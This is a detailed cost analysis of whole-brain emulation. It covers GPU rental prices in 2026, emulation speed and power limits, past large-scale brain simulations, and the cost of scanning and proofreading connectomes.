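The essay's price of $2 per hour was about right at the start of 2026, but rents have risen since. The market-data firm Silicon Data put an H100 at just under $2 in January and nearly $3 by August, according to World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). In mid-October an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Customers who rent without a long commitment can pay more. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price to $4.50 on 1 October, as Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reported.

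The transaction price is the best of these for estimating costs, although it covers only smaller cloud companies. The table applies it to the essay's three cases, with the number of processors recalculated from the memory each case requires. The author rounded all three numbers down.

| Case | Synapse data | H100s in the essay | H100s recalculated | Cost per clock hour at $2 | Cost per clock hour at $2.74 |
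|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | 44,000 | $88,000 | $120,000 |
| Moderate pruning | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | 25,000 | $50,000 | $69,000 |
| Heavy pruning | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | 12,500 | $25,000 | $34,000 |

An emulation's owner would probably want a multiyear contract, and prices for those are harder to establish. According to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026), Nvidia's interim chief executive said in November that customers renewing multiyear rentals of H100-generation chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. A few weeks later, UDN's *周末鬼故事多一則？* relayed reports that multiyear contract prices had dropped sharply while short-term rents were steady.

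These prices are difficult to forecast. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that, before late 2025, most observers expected H100 rents to fall considerably as newer chips arrived. Rents also do not track the price of AI services. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the prices of language-model tokens and processor rentals moved in opposite directions during 2026.

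Because memory determines how many chips an emulation needs, the price that matters is the price per gigabyte. At Nebius's October prices, an H100 costs 5.6 cents per gigabyte-hour. The H200, which has 141 gigabytes, costs 3.8 cents, and the B300, with 288 gigabytes, costs 3.3 cents. Renting 2 petabytes would cost about $112,000 an hour on H100s and $66,000 on B300s. But 2 petabytes is only about 7,000 B300s, which might be too few to do the arithmetic fast enough, and the owner would then have to rent more. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data showing that H200 rents rose 160% in 2026, compared with 35% for the H100, which may mean that other customers are also paying for memory.

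Ordinary server memory is far cheaper than the memory on an AI chip. Nebius charges $0.0045 per gibibyte-hour (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte), or about $8,400 an hour for 2 petabytes. But server memory is also much slower, so an emulation that stored its synapses there would probably run below human speed.

### How fast an emulation could run

A machine sized to hold an emulation in memory has some spare processing power, so its owner can lower the cost of each subjective hour by running the emulation faster.

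The essay's author limits the gain to about five times human speed. The program must finish one 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time on every chip before the next begins. At $N$ times human speed, it has $100/N$ microseconds of real time for each step. With 20,000 H100s, each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons at 345 operations per neuron per step, which takes

$$\frac{4.3 \times 10^{6} \times 345}{1.3 \times 10^{14}} \approx 11 \text{ microseconds}$$

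At five times human speed, each step must finish in 20 microseconds. Updating the neurons takes 11 of these, which leaves 9 for synapses and communication between chips. Ten times human speed would allow only 10 microseconds per step, too few even for the neurons. On these figures, an hour of machine time that costs $40,000 would yield five subjective hours at $8,000 each if the emulation ran at five times human speed.

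Fivefold is probably too generous for a machine of this size. The calculation uses peak 16-bit speed, but simulating a neuron near its firing threshold may require more precise arithmetic. At 32 bits, computing the neurons alone would take 22 microseconds. Memory bandwidth is a stricter limit. At one spike per second and 10% to 30% of rated bandwidth, each machine in the table could deliver spikes at 1.2 to 3.6 times human speed. With moderate pruning and a rent of $2.74, a subjective hour would cost roughly $19,000 to $57,000.

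With ten times as many chips, each would have a tenth as many neurons to update, and the emulation might run close to ten times faster, but a subjective hour would cost no less. Someone who needed a month's thinking in a day might accept that. The author estimates that more processors stop helping at about 100 times human speed, when a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return. This limit might be flexible. Signals between distant neurons take many steps to arrive, so the chips that simulate them may not need to exchange data at every step.

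### Electricity and the brain's 20 watts

Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts. If servers, networking and cooling double this, 25,000 H100s draw 35 megawatts. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $2,800 an hour. That is about 4% of the rent at $2.74 per GPU-hour, and the rent already includes electricity. Chips stalled on memory access draw less than their rated power, so the actual electricity cost could be lower.

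The machine would draw about 1.75 million times the brain's 20 watts. Running at 3.6 times human speed, it would use about 490,000 times as much energy as the brain per hour of experience. This is partly because a synapse stores its strength where it uses it, while a processor has to fetch that strength from memory and write the result back.

Cheaper electricity would reduce the total cost only slightly. Free hardware would reduce it greatly, but electricity would still cost about $800 to $2,300 per subjective hour, depending on speed. Emulation would therefore remain expensive even if chip prices fell sharply, unless chips also became much more efficient.

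### Special-purpose chips

Neuromorphic chips put small blocks of memory next to many simple processors, which exchange messages only when a simulated neuron fires. This suits event-driven simulation because synapse data stays near the processors that use it. In 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, which can simulate up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts. In 2025 Zhejiang University announced Darwin Monkey, which has more than 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses and draws about 2,000 watts.

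Neuron counts overstate how close these machines are to a human brain. Seventy-five Hala Points could accommodate 86 billion neurons, but storing 170 trillion synapses would take about 1,330. Those would draw about 3.5 megawatts, a tenth of the power of the 25,000 H100s, and Darwin Monkey's figures give nearly the same result. Both estimates are optimistic because they use the makers' stated capacities, not measurements of a working brain model, and leave out the links between machines. The neurons these machines simulate are also simpler than the five-compartment kind.

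A tenfold saving in power would not necessarily reduce the price. Memory built into a processor costs much more per gigabyte than separate memory chips, and in an emulation most of it would hold data for idle synapses. A better design might put simple processors beside cheap, dense memory. As a rough guide, 2 petabytes at Nebius's price for server memory would cost about $8,400 per clock hour even if the processing were free, though such a machine might run fast enough to emulate several subjective hours per clock hour.

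The cost of designing a brain-emulation chip would also be shared among few buyers at first, whereas Nvidia can spread its design costs over millions of AI processors. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend developing new architectures for mammalian brains, but they report that neuroscientists have been moving from specialised supercomputers to ordinary graphics processors. Emulation may benefit more from hardware designed for other customers. According to Observer, Nvidia plans a version of its Rubin chip for scientific simulations, available in 2028. AI companies also want more and faster memory, although a chip designed for language models may not handle scattered synapses well.

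### Prices at five operation counts

The table below converts operation counts into money under ideal conditions, in which each H100 performs 67 trillion useful operations per second and never waits for memory or the network. Each chip rents for $2 or $3 an hour and draws 1.4 kilowatts including overheads. The table excludes fixed costs. The processor counts are for an emulation running at human speed, and a faster one would need proportionally more.

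| FLOP/s | Estimate it roughly matches | H100s | Price per subjective hour at $2 | Price per subjective hour at $3 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{15}$ | Carlsmith's figure for matching human abilities | 15 | $30 | $45 | 21 kilowatts |
| $10^{18}$ | Detailed scenario, event-driven, with learning | 15,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 | 21 megawatts |
| $10^{19}$ | Detailed scenario, every synapse updated at every step | 150,000 | $300,000 | $450,000 | 210 megawatts |
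| $10^{22}$ | Electrophysiology in the 2008 roadmap | 150 million | $300 million | $450 million | 210 gigawatts |
| $10^{25}$ | Metabolome in the 2008 roadmap | 150 billion | $300 billion | $450 billion | 210 terawatts |

Nobody could rent the machines in the last two rows. The essay uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2026, about a quarter of what $10^{22}$ FLOP/s requires. The metabolome model would need about sixty times the world's average electricity generation.

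The $10^{15}$ row is misleading for a different reason, which is memory. Fifteen H100s have 1.2 terabytes, but storing just one byte for each of 170 trillion synapses takes 170 terabytes, or about 2,100 H100s. At $3 an hour each, they would cost roughly $6,400 an hour, however little arithmetic the model needs. Copies of the same person that do not learn could share the stored synapses. Running about 140 of them together would bring the price back to around $45 an hour each, if the memory could serve them all quickly enough. An emulation that learns would gradually develop its own synaptic strengths and need its own memory to store them.

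## Measured simulations: what has been run, on what hardware and how fast

Completed simulations can be used to check the theoretical prices, because they show how much of a computer's rated speed a brain model can use. Nobody has run the five-compartment human model behind those prices. Researchers have run detailed models of small nervous systems, which they can test against living animals, and very large models, which test the hardware more than the biology.

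### Worms and flies

BAAIWorm, a model of *C. elegans* that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, simulates 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, each neuron is divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, and the model includes 14 types of ion channel. The simulated body has 96 muscles, and sensory input from its movement feeds back into the neurons. OpenWorm, the older community project on which BAAIWorm builds, sends signals from the neurons to the body but not yet from the body to the neurons.

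Zhao and colleagues compared five of their model neurons with electrical recordings from real cells, and set the properties of the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. An optimisation program then adjusted the synapses until the activity of pairs of neurons was correlated about as strongly as in living worms. The finished model zigzags towards a chemical attractant, as real worms do. When the researchers deleted synapses or the neurons' branches, the model's activity broke down and it moved forward poorly, so the movement depends on the simulated wiring. But the program was not required to match what biologists know about each cell's neurotransmitters, and a model tuned this way can produce the right activity for the wrong reasons.

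Even a perfect wiring diagram would not show every way that neurons signal to each other. Randi and colleagues activated neurons in living worms and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often spread in ways that the diagram does not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole fruit-fly brain in *Nature*. It connects leaky integrate-and-fire neurons according to a real fly's connectome, and each connection either excites or inhibits. The model has no body, and its synapses do not change with experience. The researchers stimulated the model's sugar-sensing taste neurons. Asimov Press reports that the resulting firing patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and that the model reproduced aspects of feeding and grooming. A single graphics processor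 can run a network of this size, so the hardware costs very little.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected a simulated fruit fly brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, to a virtual body in the physics simulator MuJoCo, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon claimed that the simulation produced several behaviours. The Decoder pointed out that the brain code Eon released was based on Shiu's published model, and that Eon had not released the new part, the connection between brain and body.

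That connection could account for much of the behaviour. A fly's brain sends commands to a nerve cord in the body, whose circuits turn them into steps. A simulation that models only the brain needs a substitute for those circuits, and one trained by machine learning might make the body walk convincingly whatever brain it was attached to. Outsiders could test this by scrambling the simulated connectome and seeing whether the fly still behaved normally, but they would need the missing code. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years.

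### A mouse cortex on Fugaku

Kuriyama, Akira and colleagues used the Neulite simulator to model the entire mouse cortex, the brain's outer layer, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. They presented the work at the supercomputing conference SC25 in November 2025. The model has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. GeekWire reports that each neuron has hundreds of compartments and that the full machine took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. On Neulite's *Publication* page, the simulator's developers describe the neurons as "perisomatic" models, meaning that only the area around the cell body has active ion channels and the branches conduct signals passively.

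Fugaku has 7.6 million processor cores, so each core handled only one or two neurons. Extra cores would have added little speed unless the programmers had split individual neurons across cores. If each neuron has 500 compartments, and each compartment needs the 690 operations per millisecond of the five-compartment scenario, the run used about 0.02% of Fugaku's peak arithmetic speed. Passive branches need less arithmetic than that, so the true share was probably lower.

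Fugaku cost about $1 billion, or $23,000 an hour over an assumed five-year life. At that rate, a simulated hour of mouse cortex costs roughly $730,000 before electricity. Scaling by neuron count to a human brain's 86 billion neurons gives about $7 billion per simulated hour, though this is likely to be far too high because a human-scale run would probably use each core more efficiently. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a much simpler model of the whole mouse brain, with one to five compartments per neuron, needs about $10^{14}$ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which a handful of current processors could provide.

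Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the simulation at the Allen Institute in Seattle, told GeekWire that a macaque brain with 6 billion neurons could fit on Fugaku. But each core would have to simulate nearly 670 times as many neurons as in that simulation, and if the time grew in proportion, one simulated second would take about six hours.

Arkhipov also stressed that running a model on a supercomputer does not make it complete or accurate. This model has no learning, no neuromodulators and only a rough representation of sensory input. Its data come from Allen Institute databases that combine measurements from many animals, so it does not represent any particular mouse.

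### Eighty-six billion simple neurons

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai has simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022, *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*). The simulation used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and ran on 14,012 graphics processors with 16 gigabytes of memory each. One simulated second took 65 seconds when the neurons fired 7 times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 times a second and 118.8 seconds at 30. The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time is for the highest of these firing rates.

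The wiring came mainly from MRI scans of one of the authors, Jianfeng Feng. The team divided his brain into about 24,000 cubes, each 3 millimetres across, and gave each cube neurons in proportion to its grey matter. A type of MRI that tracks water moving along nerve fibres provided the probability of a connection between any two cubes, but not the direction signals travel. For the circuits within each cube of cortex, the team used measurements from cats. A program then chose the individual connections at random to fit these probabilities.

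Lu and colleagues count 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 560 per neuron. The model gives each neuron in the cortex 1,000 inputs and each neuron in the cerebellum, where most of the brain's neurons are, only 100. That makes 23.9 trillion connections, exactly half the published total, probably because every connection has two kinds of receptor, one fast and one slow, and the team counted each as a synapse. If so, the model has about 280 connections per neuron, a seventh of the human figure of 2,000.

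To set the synaptic strengths, the team first adjusted a smaller version of the model, with 200 million neurons, until its simulated blood-oxygen signal followed a recording of Feng's brain at rest. The average correlation between the two was 0.93. This measures fit rather than predictive accuracy, because the team had adjusted the model to match that same recording. The team then drew the large model's synaptic strengths at random from the fitted distributions.

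A second experiment was closer to a prediction. The participant, one of the authors, looked at 30 pictures in a scanner and rated how pleasant each one was. The researchers fed the recorded activity of his visual cortex into the model and let it spread. The simulated signal's correlation with the real one averaged 0.53 over the whole brain, but only 0.37 in regions below the cortex. A formula trained on his real brain activity then predicted his ratings from the model's activity, with a correlation of 0.575. However, the input was his own brain's response to each picture, so it may already have contained some information about his ratings.

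The simulation cannot contain Feng's memories, even though the scans were of his brain, because a program randomly assigned both the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections within each region. The synapses also do not change through learning. The mouse model has similar limits, so neither simulation reproduces the behaviour or memory of a particular mammal.

### The price of a simulated hour

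At 65 times slower than real time, an hour of simulated activity takes 65 hours on 14,012 processors:

$$14{,}012 \times 65 \approx 911{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

To price this, one can treat each of the older processors as a fraction of an H100, which rents for $2.74 an hour on the transaction index. Each has a fifth of an H100's memory capacity, which implies a price of 55 cents an hour, and up to a third of its memory bandwidth, which implies up to 91 cents.

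| Average firing rate | Clock seconds per simulated second | GPU-hours per simulated hour | Price by memory capacity | Price by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 per second | 65 | 911,000 | $500,000 | $830,000 |
| 15 per second | 78.8 | 1.10 million | $610,000 | $1.0 million |
| 30 per second | 118.8 | 1.66 million | $910,000 | $1.5 million |

Even the lowest of these prices is about four times the theoretical $120,000 for an hour of the unpruned five-compartment emulation. The Fudan model should be much cheaper to run than that emulation, since it has simpler neurons, far fewer connections and time steps of 1 millisecond instead of 0.1. The longer steps also reduce accuracy somewhat. In a test on a small network, the neurons' voltages differed by about 5% within one simulated second from those computed with steps a thousand times shorter, and the error grew in longer runs.

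A fairer comparison uses the theoretical price of running the same model. Its arithmetic requires at most about $4 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s, which 60 H100s could supply under ideal conditions for about $160 an hour. Its 224 terabytes of memory would take 2,800 H100s, at $7,700 an hour. A simulated hour would have cost $7,700 if the Fudan machine had run in real time, but it ran 65 times slower, which raised the cost to about $500,000.

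Lu and colleagues found that ten times as many synapses require about nine times as much hardware. A version with as many synapses as a human brain would have seven times as many, so it would need between six and seven times the hardware. If the speed stayed the same, the price estimated from memory capacity would rise to between $3 million and $6 million per simulated hour.

### Where the time went

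*Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) measured the speed of each part of the calculation over the last 0.8 seconds of a 4-second simulation. Each processor has a peak speed of about 9 trillion operations per second, but ran at 2 to 5 billion while adding up incoming spikes, or 0.02% to 0.05% of the peak. The paper attributes the gap to scattered memory access.

The machine also spent much of its time on work that did not depend on spikes. When the firing rate more than doubled, from 7 to 15 spikes per second, the run took only 21% longer. A rough extrapolation from these two points suggests that a simulated brain with no spikes would still have taken about 53 seconds per simulated second. This matters for the theoretical estimates, which are based on a rate of about one spike per second and include large expected savings from idle synapses. At that firing rate, the Fudan model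 would probably still have run more than 50 times slower than real time.

Uneven loads may explain part of this. After every millisecond of simulated time, all the processors must wait for the slowest one. The average processor held about 6 million neurons, but some held up to 61 million, because neurons with few synapses take up less memory. Sending spikes between processors caused further delays. The team placed strongly connected groups of neurons on the same processor and routed messages through intermediaries, which cut the heaviest traffic by up to half. In a smaller test, an artificial brain in which each cube connected to only two neighbours ran considerably faster than one with realistic wiring. Estimates based on networks with simple wiring may therefore understate the cost of simulating a real brain.

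The 65-fold shortfall might not apply to an emulation on modern hardware. An H100 has five times the memory of a Fudan processor, so the same model would need fewer chips and send fewer messages between them. Better software could also distribute the neurons more evenly. But a real human connectome has more connections, and they are probably less convenient to simulate. The theoretical prices assume that a machine large enough to hold a brain can also run it at human speed or faster, and the only human-scale run with detailed timings was far slower than that.

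### Earlier runs and the next machines

In 2012, IBM's Compass program simulated 65 billion neurons, the first run with nearly as many as a human brain. The table compares it with later runs. The figures for the two oldest runs come from the survey by Lu and colleagues. Slowdown is the number of real seconds it takes to simulate one second.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Hardware | Slowdown |
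|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's Compass, 2012 | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Single point | Blue Gene/Q supercomputer | 388 |
| Cortex model, 2019 | 6 billion | 24.5 trillion | Single point | 63,504 nodes of the K computer | 322 |
| Fudan University, 2022 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Single point | 14,012 graphics processors | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | 158,976 nodes of Fugaku | Up to 32 |

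A supercomputer is made up of separate computers called nodes. For each hour that one node ran, the Fudan machine simulated roughly 100 times as many synapses as the K computer. Its nodes were newer and each had four graphics processors, but some of the gain came from using time steps ten times longer.

Some large models have run in real time. In 2019 researchers simulated a cerebellum of a billion neurons, about the size of a cat's, on a machine with 1,280 processors, and each simulated second took 0.78 seconds to run. The cerebellum has unusually regular wiring, which makes it easier to divide among processors than the rest of the brain.

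JUPITER, a European supercomputer at the Jülich research centre in Germany, is a candidate for the next human-scale run. According to *Continuous benchmarking* (2026), developers of NEST, a widely used program for simulating networks of spiking neurons, have had early access to JEDI, a smaller system built to prepare software for JUPITER. They can test and tune their software on JEDI, but this does not show how fast a human-scale model would run on JUPITER itself.

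## Records of mapping projects: what it costs to scan and model a brain

Before an emulation has any running costs, somebody has to scan a person's brain and work out the rules for how its cells behave and change. Past projects, from a worm in the 1980s to a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 2025, provide a record of scanning costs. Nobody has yet worked out the rules for any whole brain, so the cost of doing so is an estimate based on laboratory prices.

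### From tissue to wiring diagram

Technicians first pump chemicals through the brain's blood vessels to fix the tissue. For electron microscopy, they then stain it with a heavy metal such as osmium, which makes cell membranes stand out. Some laboratories cut the block into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and image each one. Others image the surface of the block, shave off a thin layer and repeat.

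The fastest machines scan with 91 electron beams at once. They can record up to 3.6 billion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second in bursts, but only 100 to 200 million once downtime and sample changes are included, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a mouse brain contains about $5 \times 10^{17}$ voxels, so twenty such machines would need

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{17} \text{ voxels}}{20 \times 2 \times 10^{8} \text{ voxels/s}} \approx 1.25 \times 10^{8} \text{ s} \approx 4 \text{ years}$$

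Expansion microscopy swells thin slices of tissue in a gel, often two or three times in succession, so that ordinary light microscopes can show finer detail. These microscopes cannot resolve anything much smaller than 250 nanometres, and some synapses are smaller than that. After a sixteenfold expansion, details 16 nanometres apart in the original tissue are about 250 nanometres apart in the gel. The procedure takes four or five days.

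Electron microscopes reveal little of a cell's chemistry and tend to miss gap junctions, where two neurons exchange current directly. LICONN, an expansion method that Tavakoli and colleagues published in 2025, stains all the protein in the tissue to show its structure and adds coloured labels for particular molecules. The labels distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses and reveal gap junctions.

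With either method, software must then follow each neuron from image to image. The thinnest fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, and one millimetre of fibre crosses 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart. The software makes split errors, which break one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, which join two neurons. Human proofreaders correct both, and their work has accounted for most of the cost of mapping a mammal's brain.

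### The falling cost per neuron

The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, or $5 million for the whole animal. The work took more than ten years, according to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent larval zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron, though this figure is partly a forecast because proofreading is still under way. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a summary of the same team's work, projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030.

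The table shows these figures multiplied by 70 million neurons for a mouse and 86 billion for a human. It also includes two per-neuron costs from Schons's essay for Asimov Press: the current cost of proofreading a rodent neuron and the cost at which a human connectome would total about $1 billion.

| Cost per neuron | Basis | Whole mouse brain | Whole human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | First worm connectome | $1.2 trillion | $1,400 trillion |
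| $1,000 | Proofreading a rodent neuron today | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | Larval zebrafish | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | Projection for 2030 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| $0.01 | Schons's target for a human | $700,000 | $860 million |

The 2030 projection requires the cost to fall much faster than it has in the past. Between 1986 and 2024 it fell by a factor of 165, halving about every five years. At that rate it would not reach $1 until the late 2050s. To reach $1 by 2030, it would have to halve about once a year, so the projection depends on new methods working as well as their developers hope.

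Cost per neuron is also a poor unit for comparing species, because imaging costs depend on the volume of tissue and tracing costs on the length and complexity of the neurons' branches. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) gives the volume of a fruit fly's brain as 0.0175 cubic millimetres and a mouse's as about 500. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. That works out to 125 cubic micrometres of tissue per neuron in the fly, 7,100 in the mouse and 14,000 in the human. A price per neuron based on mapping a fly's brain could therefore be about a hundred times too low for a human's.

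Schons reports that proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a large mouse neuron.

### From billions to millions for a mouse

A 2023 report by the medical charity Wellcome estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, according to Schons. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit developing new mapping methods, adapted the report's figures and included $400 million a year for two years to align and segment the images. The total is $8–22 billion, or about $115–315 per neuron.

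Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* estimates that the manual proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. Dividing the cost by this labour gives $70,000–210,000 per person-year. Zanichelli and colleagues cite $10 an hour for outsourced proofreaders, or about $20,000 a year, so the choice of workforce alone could change the total cost severalfold.

The same labour estimate works out to less than three hours per neuron, far below the 40 hours a large cortical cell takes. The average should be lower than 40 hours because many of a mouse's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum, but nobody has proofread enough of a mouse brain to know how much lower.

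The largest test so far is MICrONS, a project that mapped one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The team cut the tissue into 28,000 slices and charted 523 million connections (New York Times, 2025). Proofreaders have finished only about 2% of the neurons. E11 Bio (2025) reports that comprehensively tracing about 1,500 neurons took over a million manual corrections, and infers that tracing a whole mouse brain would cost tens of billions of dollars. Those figures give about 700 corrections per neuron, which is probably an overestimate. The project's own paper, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, reports that separate teams made the corrections for different studies and that completeness varies from cell to cell, so some of the million corrections went into neurons that nobody finished.

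Schons now thinks a full mouse map is possible in about five years for $100 million, roughly a hundredth of the Wellcome total. Later in the same essay he puts the first one in the "low hundreds of millions", assuming software does nearly all the proofreading. Marblestone and Payne argue for such a project in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* and think it could soon cost nearer $30 million.

### What changed after 2023

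The first of Schons's three reasons for his lower estimate is expansion microscopy. LICONN imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours on a standard light microscope. At that speed, a mouse brain would take one microscope about 370 years, or 74 microscopes five years. At $300,000 each, the 74 microscopes would cost around $22 million, compared with Wellcome's figure of $200–300 million for electron microscopy.

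Another of his reasons is PATHFINDER, a tracing system from Google Research and its partners. It divides the image into neuron fragments and generates many possible ways of joining them. A separate model then uses a larger region of the image to score whether each assembled shape resembles a real neuron. The developers tested the system on the axons in a block of mouse cortex, and reported a tenfold drop in errors and proofreading up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that the result came from high-quality images and that others still need to validate it on different data.

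Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. If one person can check that much with the system's help, checking a mouse brain would still take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years, even with an 84-fold gain.

A later result supports this reading. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) reports that Google researchers reduced PATHFINDER's errors by 4.4% by training it partly on artificial neuron shapes. They equate this reduction to 157 person-years of proofreading for a mouse brain. If the work is proportional to the number of errors, the total is about 3,600 person-years (157 / 0.044).

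At $10 an hour, 7.4 million hours of proofreading would cost $74 million. Microscopes would add $22 million, bringing the total to $96 million. Schons's $100 million is therefore just attainable, but with only $4 million left for preparing tissue, computing and mistakes. At the pay implied by Wellcome's figures, proofreading alone would cost $260–780 million.

The remaining reason is protein barcodes, which could remove much of this work. Researchers use viruses to carry genes for a set of marker proteins into a living brain, where each neuron takes up a random selection. After death, technicians stain the markers in several rounds, and the combination present in a cell is its barcode. Software can then match two fragments of a neuron even if the tissue between them is missing. E11 Bio calls its version, PRISM, "self-proofreading".

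With 25 markers there are $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible codes. Many human neurons would have to share a code, but this matters mainly when two connected neurons have the same one. If a neuron connects to 4,000 others, the chance that one of them shares its code is

$$\frac{4{,}000}{2^{25}} \approx \frac{1}{8{,}400}$$

That would affect about 10 million neurons in a brain of 80 billion, which matches the figure from Zanichelli and colleagues. Location alone would often be enough to tell these neurons apart.

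Getting the genes into the cells is a bigger problem. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a virus, injected into the bloodstream, that reaches 5–20% of brain cells. They conclude that barcoding cannot yet map a whole brain. Barcoding a person's brain would be harder still. The neurons must make the proteins while they are alive, so the method cannot work on an already preserved brain, and a living volunteer would need gene therapy throughout the brain before the scan.

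Other groups are also automating proofreading. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes manual annotation as the current bottleneck for larger maps and proposes automating part of it. *ConnectomeBench2* (2026) collects more than 716,000 expert proofreading decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly data, and reports that a vision model matched human accuracy on such decisions. The model worked across species, which is encouraging for human brains. But besides judging proposed corrections, a proofreader has to notice errors that nobody has flagged.

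Despite progress in brain mapping, Januszewski and Rieger, who work on PATHFINDER, wrote in April 2026 that reconstructing whole mammalian brains "remains far out of reach".

### Estimates for a human brain

Published figures and simple extrapolations for the cost of scanning a human brain range from about $1 billion to several hundred billion dollars, depending mainly on the type of microscope and whether they include proofreading.

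| Basis of the estimate | Cost | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome's imaging cost, scaled by volume | $480–720 billion | Electron microscopy at 2023 prices, imaging only |
| Electron microscopy with cheaper machines | About $100 billion | $1.3 million per machine, plus the same again for maintenance |
| Schons, first human connectome | About $100 billion | A thousand times the cost of a mouse, with proofreading automated |
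| Schons, later connectomes | Tens of billions | Microscopes already paid for |
| Expansion microscopy with faster optics | $1–4 billion | Microscopes only, imaging the tissue once |

Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30,000 electron microscopes would need a decade to scan a human brain. At 200 million voxels per second, the fastest sustained speed, the scan would take 190,000 machine-years, which means buying 38,000 microscopes if each lasts five years. Each costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and lifetime maintenance costs about as much again. The total comes to $100 billion only if the average price is about $1.3 million, which seems low for the fastest models.

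The lowest estimates rely on a microscope that does not exist yet. At LICONN's speed, scanning a human brain would take around 890,000 microscope-years. Some light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate one thin plane of tissue at a time, record voxels 56 times faster. Their resolution is too coarse to trace neurons, but if engineers could combine that speed with LICONN's detail, the scan would take about 16,000 microscope-years. At up to $250,000 each, the 16,000 microscopes needed to finish in one year would cost up to $4 billion. Using 4,000 microscopes would take four years and cost up to $1 billion.

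Preparing the tissue would add relatively little to the cost. Technicians would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, each needing perhaps 1.5 to 2.5 hours of hands-on work. That is up to 3 million hours, or $150 million at an assumed $50 an hour.

Storage is a larger expense than the microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the raw images would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least an eighth of the world's digital storage in 2025. The best compression they report would shrink 2.4 zettabytes to about 19 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, keeping the compressed images for a year would cost $4.5 billion. A project that bought its own disks, or deleted images once it had traced them, would pay less.

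Extra staining rounds could also multiply the cost of imaging. A microscope can detect perhaps four to six molecular labels in one pass. If a scan needs five passes to capture the relevant receptors or barcodes, the project needs $20 billion of microscopes instead of $4 billion, or the scan takes five times as long.

If people still had to do the proofreading, it would cost far more than the low estimates of $1–4 billion for a human scan. At 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour, they would need about 18 billion hours to proofread a human brain, which would cost $180 billion even at $10 an hour. Meeting the low estimates therefore requires software that corrects nearly all of its own errors, or barcodes that work throughout a human brain.

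Schons estimated the human costs by multiplying those for a mouse by 1,000, at today's equipment prices. By volume, the human brain is 2,400 times the size of a mouse's. He expects the first convincing human emulation to cost only tens of billions of dollars, less than his figure for the connectome alone. The two figures are compatible if equipment becomes much cheaper by the late 2040s, when he expects the emulation. He warns that his projection could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

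### Learning how neurons behave and change

A connectome records which neurons were connected at the moment of death. To run it, programmers also need to know how each neuron responds to incoming signals and how its synapses change afterwards. Two synapses can look the same under an electron microscope but contain different receptors, so they respond differently to the same signal. Even a complete list of the receptors would not show how synapses change, because that depends on chains of chemical reactions inside the cell. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, can take effect within an hour and stop a person from forming new memories, without any change in the wiring that a scan would detect.

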